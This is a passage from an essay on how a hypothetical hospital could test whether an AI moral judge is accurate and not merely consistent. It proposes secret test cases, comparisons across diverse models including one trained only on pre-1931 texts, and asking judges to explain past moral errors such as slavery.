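The hospital could begin with moral cases that few people dispute, but it needs ones on which different principles give different verdicts. In the prying example, perhaps everyone agrees about the six cases in which the victim finds out. The consistent judge would get all six right, and the staff might wrongly trust it on the other four. Suppose instead that a night porter secretly photographs unconscious patients, who never learn about it. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, but the judge's principle allows it. Because the judge is consistent, this one failure also casts doubt on its verdicts in the four disputed cases.

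Ten good tests of this kind could be much stronger evidence than consistency. Suppose an accurate judge gets each one right 95% of the time, an inaccurate judge gets each one right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The accurate judge then has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, and the inaccurate judge about 3%. Passing all ten would raise the probability that a judge is accurate from 50% to 95%. The tests should cover many different principles, because the errors would not be independent if one false principle could affect several answers. The staff should also write new cases and keep them secret, because developers might otherwise train their systems to pass.

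In an essay published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discusses a related plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that system about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the best way to reason about physics might not be the best way to reason about ethics. A reader pressed this objection in the comments there, and the reply was to add philosophical cases in which we are already confident of the answer. The reader wanted developers to also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. The hospital could do this too, but it would have to rely on its own moral and philosophical judgment.

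Agreement among systems would be better evidence if they had learned from different data. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* includes a language model trained only on English texts from before 1931, and a modern model with the same architecture for comparison. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* suggests that such models could show which traits language models share and which come from particular training texts. If both models condemned an act that most writers of the 1920s also condemned, they might be repeating their sources. Agreement on a verdict that neither set of texts favoured would be stronger evidence, though it could still come from something common to all human writing.

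Choosing judges for their differences can also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker models with different errors raised this to 3.8. But on the same questions, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best group of three.

A judge would also deserve more trust if it could explain why people made past moral mistakes, such as accepting slavery. Saying that slavery was wrong is not enough, because a modern language model has read this many times. A good explanation would identify what misled people, for example that slave owners profited from slavery and few of them listened to the people they enslaved. We could then look for similar mistakes today, perhaps among convenient beliefs about people or animals whose complaints we seldom hear.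 If a judge applied this explanation to its own training data and rejected some popular views as a result, we would have some reason to think it was doing more than repeating what it had read.

Researchers could try this with a model that knows nothing after 1930. They could ask it which widely accepted practices of its time were wrong, and see whether it named racial segregation and the laws that put wives under their husbands' authority. A realist would have to assume that later generations were right about these practices, which few people now dispute. If the model defended them all with perfect consistency, the hospital would have a good reason not to rely on a newer model's consistency.
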